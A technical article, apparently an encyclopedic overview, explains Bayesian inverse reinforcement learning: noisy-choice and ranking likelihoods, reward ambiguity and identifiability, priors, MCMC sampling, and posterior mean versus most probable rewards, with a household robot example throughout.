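# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning from ranked demonstrations and the problem of ambiguous intent

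## What is being inferred, and from what data?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from how they behave. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a numerical measure of success, and a program searches, mostly by trial and error, for behaviour that scores well on it. In IRL, the program starts with someone's behaviour, such as driving through traffic, flying a helicopter or carrying cups across a room, and looks for a measure of success that would explain it.

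Learning from demonstrations is useful because people can often show a machine roughly what they want when they couldn't write it down as a formula. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), use driving as an example, since a driver balances several aims but would struggle to say how much weight each one gets. Economists face a version of the same problem. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, and a health researcher who wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit when they pick treatments. In these cases, the researcher wants to know how good each outcome was for the person deciding, but the data record only situations and decisions.

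### States, policies and returns

IRL uses the vocabulary of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is one of the options available to it there. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) gives chess as an example, where the states are the possible positions of the pieces and the actions are the legal moves. Transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each possible next state after a given action. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run.

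The *reward function*, R, assigns each state (or each action in a state) a number for how good it is. In chess, it might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. For a robot driving to a target, it might be minus the remaining distance. In IRL, the reward function represents the person's intent. This representation is crude because it reduces everything the person cares about to one number per state, but it is enough to determine which policies are best.

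The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. For long or endless runs researchers usually discount, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for only γᵗ of its face value, with the discount factor γ somewhere between 0 and 1:

return = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 in a row come to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 instead of 3. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. The *value* of a policy is its average return over chance events in the environment and the policy, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. Single decisions are graded by Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

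If every state can have its own reward, a large problem has an unmanageable number of unknowns. So it is common to assume, as Abbeel and Ng did, that the reward is a weighted sum of measured features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of features, where the features φ are known and the weights w are not. Brown points out that this loses no generality in principle, because a feature can itself be a complicated non-linear function of the state. In practice, someone has to choose suitable features. The assumption makes a trajectory's return easy to compute, because it is the weights times the trajectory's *feature totals*, which are the sums of each feature along the trajectory.

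Take a household robot that carries cups to its owner's guests. Two features matter, cups delivered and spills. The owner's weights, which the robot can't see, are 0.6 for a delivered cup and −0.8 for a spill. The robot makes three runs:

| Run | Cups delivered | Spills | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 × 0.6 − 0 × 0.8 = 1.2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.0 |

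There is no discounting here. The true ranking is B over A over C, even though A delivered the most cups. The squares of the two weights add up to 1 (0.36 + 0.64), but this is only a convention for fixing the scale. Multiplying both weights by ten would not change the ranking. The robot has to infer the pair (0.6, −0.8), or something close enough to act on, from the runs and whatever the owner reveals about them.

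### Why not just copy?

Behavioural cloning skips intent altogether. It trains a program to map states to actions the way the demonstrator did, much as one might train it to label photographs. This takes little computation, but Brown objects that it captures how a person acted and leaves out why. A small copying error can take the program into a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy, and the errors then compound. Copying also preserves mistakes, so a program that clones run A learns to repeat the spill.

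*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), among other early works, argues for IRL because the reward function is generally the most compact and transferable description of a task. If someone moves the furniture, a household robot's old sequence of actions becomes useless, but the owner still dislikes spills, and the robot can compute a new policy from that preference.

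IRL needs a theory of the demonstrator, because behaviour is evidence about wants only under some assumption about how wants turn into behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, rather than, say, trying things out to see what happens, and that the expert follows a fixed policy that doesn't change with experience. The fixed policy lets them treat each observed decision as a separate piece of evidence and multiply the probabilities together.

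Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat IRL as a case of preference elicitation, the older problem in decision theory of finding out which outcomes someone prefers and by how much. Decision theory assumes only that the person maximises expected utility. They make explicit the further assumption that this utility is a discounted sum of step-by-step rewards, which can be wrong. Their counterexample is an agent collecting gold coins in a maze with traps, whose utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out and zero if it doesn't.

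### From behaviour to probabilities

The same behaviour usually fits many reward functions, so Bayesian methods don't pick one. They spread probability over all the candidates. The *prior*, P(R), is how plausible each reward function was before anyone looked at the data. The *likelihood*, P(D | R), is the probability of the data D if R were the true reward function. Multiply the two, rescale so that everything adds up to 1, and the result is the *posterior*:

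P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

Suppose there are only two candidates, that the owner minds spills and that the owner doesn't, and they start out equally probable. If the owner's behaviour is three times as probable under the first, the posterior probability that the owner minds spills is 75%.

All the psychology sits in the likelihood. Nearly all the work in this field fills it in with the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality or the softmax rule. A person who faces several options with values v₁, v₂ and so on picks option i with probability

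P(i) = exp(βvᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βvⱼ)

The inverse temperature β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1. When the data are demonstrations, the options are the actions available in a state, and their values are the Q(s, a) from above. Slightly inferior actions are then common and terrible ones are rare, which is roughly how competent people behave.

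Kang derives the exponential from a model in which each option's total is its true value plus a fresh random shock, and the person chooses the option with the largest total. The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, for which the chance that a total with true value v falls below x is exp(−exp(−(x − v))). The person chooses option k when its total lands at some x and all the other totals fall below x. Integrating over every possible x gives the probability of that choice, which is exactly exp(vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ). A larger factor β corresponds to smaller shocks. Econometricians have modelled choice this way for decades. Machine learning researchers reached the same formula by assuming that a person gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, and Kang proves that the two models can't be distinguished using records of states and actions.

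In Kang's version, the value of an action accounts for future shocks (or the future bonus). Ramachandran and Amir instead use the value of acting optimally from the next step on, so their expert sometimes makes mistakes but always plans as if it will make no more.

With two options, divide the top and bottom of the formula by exp(βv₁):

P(1 over 2) = exp(βv₁) / (exp(βv₁) + exp(βv₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v₁ − v₂)))

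This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. The probability of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their values. For rankings, the options are whole trajectories and their values are their returns. Run B's return is 0.2 higher than run A's, so an owner with β = 1 ranks B above A with probability 0.55. At β = 10 the probability is 0.88. Run C's return is 2.2 lower than B's, and even the owner with β = 1 ranks that pair correctly 90% of the time. Under this model, people make most of their mistakes when comparing trajectories with similar returns.

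### Near-optimal, unranked and ranked demonstrations

The methods differ a good deal in the data they require from people. The classic input is a set of near-optimal demonstrations, recorded as pairs of a state and the action that someone good at the task took there. Each pair is evidence against every reward function under which another action would have been much better. Brown notes that Bayesian IRL can also work from partial runs, or from pairs that don't follow one another.

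Unranked imperfect demonstrations are stored in the same form, but some or all of the runs are poor and nobody has marked which. The robot's three runs are an example if the owner doesn't comment on them. If the learner treats them as near-optimal, it has to infer a reward that makes the spills look deliberate. Lowering β allows for clumsiness, but each action then carries less information. Some of the earlier remedies that Brown surveys require most of the demonstrations to come from an expert, so that the bad ones stand out. Others require someone to sort the runs into good and bad clusters beforehand.

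Ranked demonstrations are imperfect trajectories together with an order from worse to better. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, write the order as a set of pairs (i, j), each meaning that trajectory j is better than trajectory i. The pairs carry no scores, and they need not cover every comparison. For the robot, the full ranking amounts to three pairs (A below B, C below A, C below B), but an owner who had watched only two of the runs could still supply one. The likelihood of the whole set is the Bradley–Terry probability of each pair, multiplied together:

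P(ranking | R) = Π exp(βR(τⱼ)) / (exp(βR(τᵢ)) + exp(βR(τⱼ)))

Here τᵢ and τⱼ are the two trajectories in a pair, and R(τ) is the plain undiscounted sum of rewards along a trajectory.

With demonstrations, β described how well someone performs the task, but with rankings it describes how well they judge a performance. Many people can judge a task they can't do. For example, an owner with a bad back may be unable to carry a tray but still know which run was best.

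A program can also produce the ranking, and Brown and colleagues mention two ways to do this. It can rank a learner's later attempts above earlier ones, or it can add random noise to a copied policy and rank the noisier runs lower. Both methods save labour, but the rankings are only as good as the assumptions that practice improves performance and that noise worsens it.

### A short line of descent

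Ng and Russell (2000) brought IRL into machine learning with *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and described all the reward functions that would make it so. This set was inconveniently large, a problem they called degeneracy. They chose from it with a heuristic that favours rewards separating the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

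In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir replaced the rule of thumb with a posterior distribution over reward functions. They also showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of theirs, returning the most probable reward function under a particular prior when the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis generalised the approach in 2011 by also putting a prior on β, so that the demonstrator's reliability could be inferred from the data. They reported policies that satisfied the demonstrator's preferences better than the demonstrator's own behaviour did.

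Rankings became central in 2019 with two methods that Brown describes in the dissertation. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations, and D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) generates its own rankings by adding noise. Each returns one best-fitting reward function with no measure of uncertainty. Bayesian REX, which Brown and colleagues published in 2020, also learns from rankings but samples from a full posterior over reward functions.

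The most recent work has partly returned to inferring sets of reward functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far from optimal they may be. Each limit defines the set of reward functions under which that demonstrator is no worse than declared, and the result is the intersection of these sets. This approach needs no noisy-choice model or β, but a limit that understates how far a demonstrator is from optimal can exclude the true reward function.

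## Why do many reward functions fit the same behaviour?

People can do the same thing for different reasons, and a record of their actions doesn't include those reasons. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give a simple example in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves from location A to location B, perhaps because it likes B or perhaps because it dislikes A. Both explanations fit, and watching the agent make the same move again won't show which is right.

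The ambiguity has several sources, and some matter much more than others. It ranges from a choice of units for the reward to uncertainty about whether a robot's owner wants cups delivered at all.

### Constant rewards and changes of units

Ng and Russell's 2000 degeneracy argument begins with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy earns the same reward under this function, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. The function therefore fits an owner who carries cups carefully to the guests as well as it fits one who throws them.

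Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no experiment can rule out that an agent is indifferent, because an indifferent agent may act exactly like one with strong preferences. An algorithm that always recognised indifferent agents would have to misjudge some agents that do have preferences. They therefore let the algorithm output anything for an indifferent agent, as long as it is right about all the others. Under the noisy-choice model, by contrast, an indifferent agent picks every action equally often, so an owner who avoids spills nine times out of ten is very unlikely to be indifferent.

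The choice of units is a second source of ambiguity. As with the robot's weights, multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no comparison. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't either, if runs go on forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 1 in every state adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to the return of every run. This no longer holds if runs can end early, because a bonus for each step gives the agent a reason to prolong the run. In Amin and Singh's example, a world of four states, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 express the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They regard this kind of ambiguity as superficial, which seems right, since a change of units, such as from dollars to cents, doesn't change which behaviour is best.

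Doubling a noisy agent's rewards and halving β gives the same choice probabilities, so an observer can work out the scale of the rewards only if they know β.

### Potential shaping

It is also possible to change the rewards in a way that looks drastic and still leaves the best behaviour alone. Potential shaping attaches a number h(s), the potential, to each state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, take the definition from a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. If R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and landing in s′, the shaped reward is

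R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The agent receives a state's potential, discounted by one step, when it enters the state, and gives the potential back when it leaves.

For example, a run of two steps might have rewards of 0 and then 1, a discount factor of 0.9, and potentials of 0 at the start, 2 in the middle and 0 at the end. The first shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and the second is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1. The original return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the shaped return is 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9. The returns are equal even though the original reward implies that the person only wants the second step, while the shaped reward implies that they want the first and dislike the second.

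When a reward is shaped with a potential function h, the potentials of intermediate states cancel because each enters the return once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. This leaves only −h at the start plus a discounted h at the end. The last term is zero for a terminal state, by definition, and discounting shrinks it to zero in an endless run. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every run from a given starting state by the same amount, so the original and shaped rewards have the same optimal policies. Ng and colleagues showed that this holds in every environment, provided that the shaping formula uses the agent's discount factor.

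### Choices the demonstrator never faced

Some ambiguity remains because the demonstrator was never observed in a situation where the possible reward functions would lead to different behaviour. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The obvious explanation is that only x has value, but another square, y, may also have some value, though less than x, and the agent may pass through it whenever one of the shortest paths goes that way. Both explanations predict the same policy in this maze. In a maze with different walls, the agent's route shows that y has value. In a third layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows roughly how their values compare.

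The ambiguity is extreme for states that the demonstrator never enters. Skalse and colleagues show that a perfect expert's trajectories allow almost any reward in those states, as long as it is not so high that the expert should have gone there. If the robot's owner never carries cups into the garden, they may dislike the garden or just slightly prefer the living room. Given enough time, a noisy demonstrator wanders into every reachable state, which removes this particular source of ambiguity.

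### The feasible set of an optimal policy

For a perfect expert, Ng and Russell wrote down all the reward functions that fit. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and list them in a vector R with one entry per state. Let P_π be the table of next-state probabilities when the agent follows the observed policy π, and P_a the same table when it takes action a everywhere. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

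(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of following π from each state. Multiplying by P_π gives the average value of the states that the expert's action leads to, and multiplying by P_a gives the same for the alternative. The inequality therefore requires that no single departure from π leads anywhere better.

Each row of this condition is a linear inequality in R, so the reward functions that satisfy it form a half-space whose boundary passes through zero. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) of these half-spaces, one for each action the expert did not choose in each state. The feasible reward set is their intersection. It is a cone with the zero reward at its tip, so it contains every positive multiple of each of its members.

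Suppose the household robot learns only that run B is the best of the three. B is at least as good as A when 2w₁ ≥ 3w₁ + w₂, which simplifies to w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. B is at least as good as C when 2w₁ ≥ w₁ + 2w₂, or w₁ ≥ 2w₂. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, not its scale. The directions that satisfy both conditions run from 206.6° to 315°, measured anticlockwise from the axis for delivered cups, and cover about 30% of the circle.

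The owner's true weights, 0.6 for a cup and −0.8 for a spill, lie at 306.9°. Every direction in the feasible range penalises spills, so the robot has learned that much. But more than half of the range, from 206.6° to 270°, also penalises delivering cups. The weights −0.6 and −0.8 are one example:

| Run | Cups | Spills | Return with weights 0.6, −0.8 | Return with weights −0.6, −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
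| A | 3 | 1 | 1.0 | −2.6 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Robot stays in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of weights give B the highest score among the demonstrated runs. Under the second set, though, the robot would score highest by staying in the kitchen. If the owner also ranked A above C, that would rule out the second set.

Amin and Singh measured the size of the problem in simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They gave the learner the agent's complete optimal policy in one maze and used Ng and Russell's heuristic to choose a reward from the feasible set. They tried 100 random mazes and ten settings of the heuristic's penalty on large rewards. Even the best combination of maze and setting left an error of more than 5 on the worst-estimated square, which is over half the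 value of the most valuable square. The heuristic causes some of that error, but choosing one reward from the set by any rule would still involve guessing.

If rewards can depend on the action as well as the state, even more reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that gives 1 for the action the expert took in each state and 0 for any other action always fits.

### What a noisy demonstrator reveals

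A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a perfect expert, who shows only which action is best. Under the noisy-choice model, bad mistakes are rarer than small ones, so the frequency of a mistake indicates how much worse that action is. With β = 1, for example, someone who takes one action nine times as often as another in the same state values it about 2.2 higher (the natural logarithm of 9). This advantage depends on the mistakes following the model's formula. When an observer doesn't know how a person errs, the errors are another source of ambiguity.

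Even with the right formula and a known β, one number per state stays free, and a few lines of algebra show why. Write v(s) for the value of being in state s, counting the effect of future noise as Kang's version of the model does. In that version the choice rule is

π(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − v(s)))

Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = v(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s). But Q(s, a) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the reward gives

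R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An observer who knows the environment, the discount factor and β, and who has watched long enough to know the policy, knows everything on the right-hand side except v. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that v can be anything. Whatever numbers someone assigns to the states, the formula yields exactly one reward function, and a noisily optimal agent with that reward behaves just as the observed agent did.

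Two choices of v give rewards that differ by potential shaping, where h is the difference between the two choices. The theorem therefore means that the behaviour of a noisily optimal agent in one known environment determines the reward only up to shaping. Magnac and Thesmar proved this for the econometric version of the model in 2002, as Kang recounts. Skalse and colleagues find the same ambiguity in Ramachandran and Amir's version.

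If v is zero everywhere, the reward is just (1/β) log π(a|s). This member of the family reproduces the observed behaviour but explains very little, because the agent appears to choose each action for its own sake, with no regard for what comes next. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods based on maximum entropy tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

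Cao and colleagues also give a simple count. In a world of 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 40 unknown numbers. The policy supplies 4 probabilities per state, but only 3 are independent because they add up to 1. That makes 30 in all, a shortfall of 10, or one for each state. If the reward may change from one time step to the next, as in the problem that Shehab and colleagues study, the shortfall recurs at every step.

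More demonstrations make the 30 numbers more precise. They can't supply the other ten, because the data never depended on them. In Bayesian terms, suppose that two reward functions R₁ and R₂ give every possible data set the same probability. Then

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

however large D is. If the prior held R₁ to be twice as plausible as R₂, the posterior will still do so after a million observations. The posterior does concentrate as data come in, but it concentrates on the feasible set, and within the set it keeps the proportions of the prior. A method that reports one sharply defined reward from a single environment has taken part of its answer from its assumptions.

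Econometricians usually make such an assumption openly. Following Magnac and Thesmar, they assume they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst specifies its cost beforehand. Kang shows that this determines all the other rewards, and calls it a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is fair if the model only has to explain the observed behaviour. But if the anchor's assumed reward is wrong by different amounts in different states, the method returns a shaped version of the true reward, and the analyst can't detect the error from the data.

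### When a second discount factor or environment is enough

Observing an agent with a different discount factor can help distinguish between reward functions that fit the same behaviour. In the earlier two-step run, the original rewards were 0 and 1, and the shaped rewards were 1.8 and −1. Suppose the agent can also exit at the start, which gives an immediate reward of 0.7 and ends the run. Shaping leaves this reward unchanged because the potential is zero at both ends. A perfectly rational agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the two-step route at 0.9 under either reward function, so it takes the route. An impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values the route at 0.5 under the original rewards and takes the exit. Under the shaped rewards, it values the route at 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 and takes the route. An observer who sees the impatient agent exit can therefore rule out the shaped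 rewards.

Cao and colleagues prove a general result for noisily optimal agents. Suppose two agents share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in the transition probabilities of their environments, and the observer knows these and both policies. Writing the formula above for each agent and subtracting one from the other makes the reward drop out. This leaves a linear equation for every state and action, with only the two agents' state values as unknowns. The observer can then recover the reward up to an added constant if the pair of problems is "value-distinguishing". The condition concerns functions w and w̃ of the state for which

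w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

in every state and for every action, where the tildes mark the second agent's problem. The pair is value-distinguishing if this can happen only when at least one of the two functions is constant.

Any two different discount factors meet the condition in a world of two states where the agent can either stay or switch, but no pair does if actions don't affect where the agent goes next. Most realistic problems lie between these cases, and Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are close to redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. It is also hard to find two people who want exactly the same thing and differ only in patience. Changing one person's environment is often easier, and an experimenter who can choose the new environment can do better still.

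A deadline can have a similar effect. With one step to go, an agent's choice depends only on the immediate reward and the payoff for the final state, while its earlier choices also depend on the rewards of later steps. Cao and colleagues show that the change in behaviour as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the observer knows the final payoff, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. The observer needs many runs to estimate a separate policy for each time step.

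### When ambiguity is harmless

Ambiguity about the reward function matters only if the remaining candidates lead to different decisions. An application tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well give the same result when used, a property Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity tolerance. For example, an application that computes an optimal policy for the original environment tolerates shaping, because shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal there.

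Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that all the reward functions compatible with a noisily optimal policy rank all policies in the same order in the environment where the agent acted. A perfect expert's behaviour doesn't guarantee this. If the expert sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best, its behaviour determines which policies are optimal, but not how the others compare. In the robot example, if run B becomes impossible, the true weights rank A above C, while the weights that penalise cups rank C above A.

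This ambiguity can cause errors when the environment changes. In the example with the exit, a robot that learned the shaped reward from the patient agent would choose correctly if it also used a discount factor of 0.9, but wrongly with a factor of 0.5. New transition probabilities can also lead to wrong choices. Suppose the learner has assigned a reward of 1.8 to going forward from the start, because that used to lead to the middle state. Someone then closes a door, so that going forward ends the run with nothing. The learned reward for going forward is still 1.8, more than the 0.7 for the exit, so the robot goes forward anyway.

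Another ambiguity arises when rewards depend on an action's outcome, since behaviour depends only on the average reward across possible outcomes. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 0 and 0 then fit exactly as well as rewards of +1000 and −1000, because both average 0. If the probabilities shift to 51% and 49%, the first pair still averages 0 but the second averages 20, which could outweigh everything else the agent cares about.

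Skalse and Abate prove this using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when two functions rank all policies alike, to a maximum of 1. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some pair of reward functions that fit the original behaviour equally well are at a distance of 1 in the new environment. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next.

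These are worst cases and may overstate the danger. The coin-flip example suggests that rewards have to be enormous to exploit a tiny change in probabilities, and a prior that makes enormous rewards improbable would give such candidates little weight. Skalse and Abate point out that some of their negative results disappear if the true reward is known to belong to a restricted class. For example, no two reward functions that each reward a single transition differ by shaping. Most potentials also can't be reproduced by a reward built from two features, like the robot's. But the restriction has to be true. If the owner also cares about noise, which isn't among the features, the robot will find weights for cups and spills that fit the owner's behaviour as well as they can, and those weights may stop working when the furniture moves.

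## How does Bayesian inference work when demonstrations are not ranked?

When nobody has ranked the demonstrations, the evidence is the expert's choice of action in each state. Ramachandran and Amir multiply the noisy-choice probabilities of these actions to get the likelihood:

P(D | R) = Π exp(βQ*(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b; R))

Here Q*(s, a; R) is the action value Q(s, a) when R is the reward function, and the sum runs over every action b the expert could have taken in state s.

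A reward function scores well on this formula if it makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives, even if it doesn't make them good.

### One choice among three runs

Suppose the household robot sees its owner choose run B when runs A and C were also possible. It treats this as a single noisy choice with β = 1 and compares the owner's true weights with a pair of weights that penalises both spills and delivered cups.

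| Weights (cup, spill) | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, −0.8 (true) | 1.0 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.52 |
| −0.71, −0.71 | −2.8 | −1.4 | −2.1 | 0.58 |

The choice of B favours the wrong weights, even though the owner made no mistake. Under the true weights, A's extra cup nearly makes up for its spill, so B is only 0.2 better than A and the model gives A a 42% chance of being chosen. The wrong weights penalise cups, which makes A the worst run and increases B's lead over the next-best run to 0.7, so the choice of B becomes more likely. B's return is negative under these weights, but the choice probabilities depend only on differences between returns.

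The evidence is weak, at about 1.1 to 1, but it still leads the robot to a bad plan. If every direction of the weight vector was equally plausible beforehand, the posterior probability is 79% that the owner dislikes spills and 51% that the owner dislikes delivered cups. The average weights are −0.02 for a cup and −0.45 for a spill, so a robot that maximises this average reward stays in the kitchen.

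More choices help identify the true weights if the owner is as noisy as the model assumes. Five choices of B, four of A and one of C would favour the true weights by about 10 to 1, because the wrong weights, which penalise cups, make A an unlikely choice. If the owner picked B all ten times, the odds would be almost 3 to 1 in favour of the wrong weights.

### What the prior adds

Someone who serves drinks to guests presumably wants the cups to arrive, so the prior can rule out negative weights for cups. With that prior, the average weights after the single choice become 0.59 for a cup and −0.42 for a spill, and the robot leaves the kitchen. It now prefers run A to run B, because one noisy choice is only slight evidence that the owner minds spills more than they value an extra cup.

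Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems. A uniform prior suits a learner that knows only the range of the rewards. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior, which peaks at zero, suits problems where most states have rewards near zero, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the range suits tasks with a few goal states. For simulated adventure games in which an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon, they used a prior that links the rewards of similar states, such as two states that differ only in whether a door is locked after the agent has the treasure. This prior recovered the rewards significantly better than the uninformed priors did.

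Where the likelihood is flat, the prior alone determines the posterior. Suppose each of the three runs passes a sleeping dog once. The owner's weight on disturbing the dog then adds the same amount to all three returns and cancels out of the formula, so the posterior for that weight equals the prior. A good prior is still useful here, but the robot's estimate of the weight comes from whoever chose the prior, not from the owner.

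The likelihood can also stay flat when several rewards change together. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in a grid of nine squares, where the expert walked to a corner that ended the run. The corner's true reward was +10, but the posterior also allowed mildly negative values, because the expert might have been escaping from worse squares. In the posterior samples, the corner was negative only when other squares were negative too. A separate range for each reward would not show this connection.

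### The sampler and the cost of planning

The posterior is too complicated to calculate directly, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Pick a random reward function from a fine grid of possible ones, and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring point on the grid.
3. Compute the action values under the proposed rewards. If some action now beats the one in the current policy, find the new optimal policy.
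4. Divide the posterior probability of the proposal by that of the current reward function. Accept the proposal if the ratio is at least 1, and otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Return to step 2, and keep the reward functions visited along the way as samples.

A proposal that is half as probable as the current point has a 50% chance of acceptance. The constant that makes the posterior add up to 1 is unknown, but it cancels out of the ratio of the two probabilities. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

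The third step takes the most computation. Q* depends on the best possible behaviour from the next step onward, so changing the reward of one square can alter the best route from squares far away. The sampler therefore has to solve a planning problem to find out how well a proposed reward function explains even one action. PolicyWalk reduces this work by starting from the previous policy, which is often still optimal or nearly so. While the policy stays the same, the sampler can find the action values by solving a set of linear equations.

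Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows only about as fast as the square of the number of states, N. The proof requires every reward to be smaller than some constant divided by N. They consider this harmless because rescaling the rewards doesn't change the optimal policy, but under the noisy-choice model, smaller rewards at a fixed β make the expert's choices more random. Within this limit, and with about one observation per state, the full dataset can shift the odds between two reward functions by only a bounded factor. The guarantee is therefore of little use when the data are informative.

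Bajgar and colleagues divided PolicyWalk's running time by its number of effective samples, a count that adjusts for successive samples being nearly the same. Each effective sample took 0.86 seconds in a world of 9 states, 9 seconds with 36 states and 246 seconds with 144. At that rate, a thousand effective samples for a 12 by 12 grid take almost three days. Larger problems need a neural network to estimate the action values. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training one such network can take hours and the sampler would have to do this thousands of times.

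### The mean or the most probable reward

To get a single policy from the sampled rewards, Ramachandran and Amir recommend optimizing for the posterior mean reward. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits each state. Its average value over the posterior therefore equals its value under the mean reward, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected value. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) use the samples for another purpose, to bound how much a policy could lose.

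Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the single most probable reward function to the mean, because the mean also averages over reward functions that don't fit the behaviour. They give an example with five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the expert always tries to move right. The learner is given the expert's action in every state and has to estimate only the two end rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 and have priors that peak at the true values. Even so, the policy for the mean reward chooses the return action in the leftmost state, while the policy for the most probable reward matches the expert's.

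The averages seem to be off because the priors are very wide compared with the permitted range. This pulls both estimates towards the middle, which raises the left reward and lowers the right one. The example is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's result, which is only that the mean gives the best policy on average if the posterior is right. But it shows that this policy can differ from what the expert demonstrably did.

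In Choi and Kim's experiments, the most probable reward usually produced a better policy than the mean reward. In a 24 by 24 grid with 36 unknown weights and the correct Gaussian prior, its policy fell short of the expert's value by 0.16, compared with 2.21 for the mean. With 144 weights, the shortfalls were 0.45 and 0.54. The mean did better in one 32 by 32 grid with a uniform prior, falling short by 0.35 compared with 1.63 for the most probable reward. Some of the difference may come from the sampling, since a walk that stops too early gives a poor estimate of the mean.

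In the robot example, neither the mean nor the most probable weights give a good plan, because the robot stays in the kitchen with both. With the uniform prior on directions, the most probable weights are about −0.21 for a cup and −0.98 for a spill.

### Ways around the planning step

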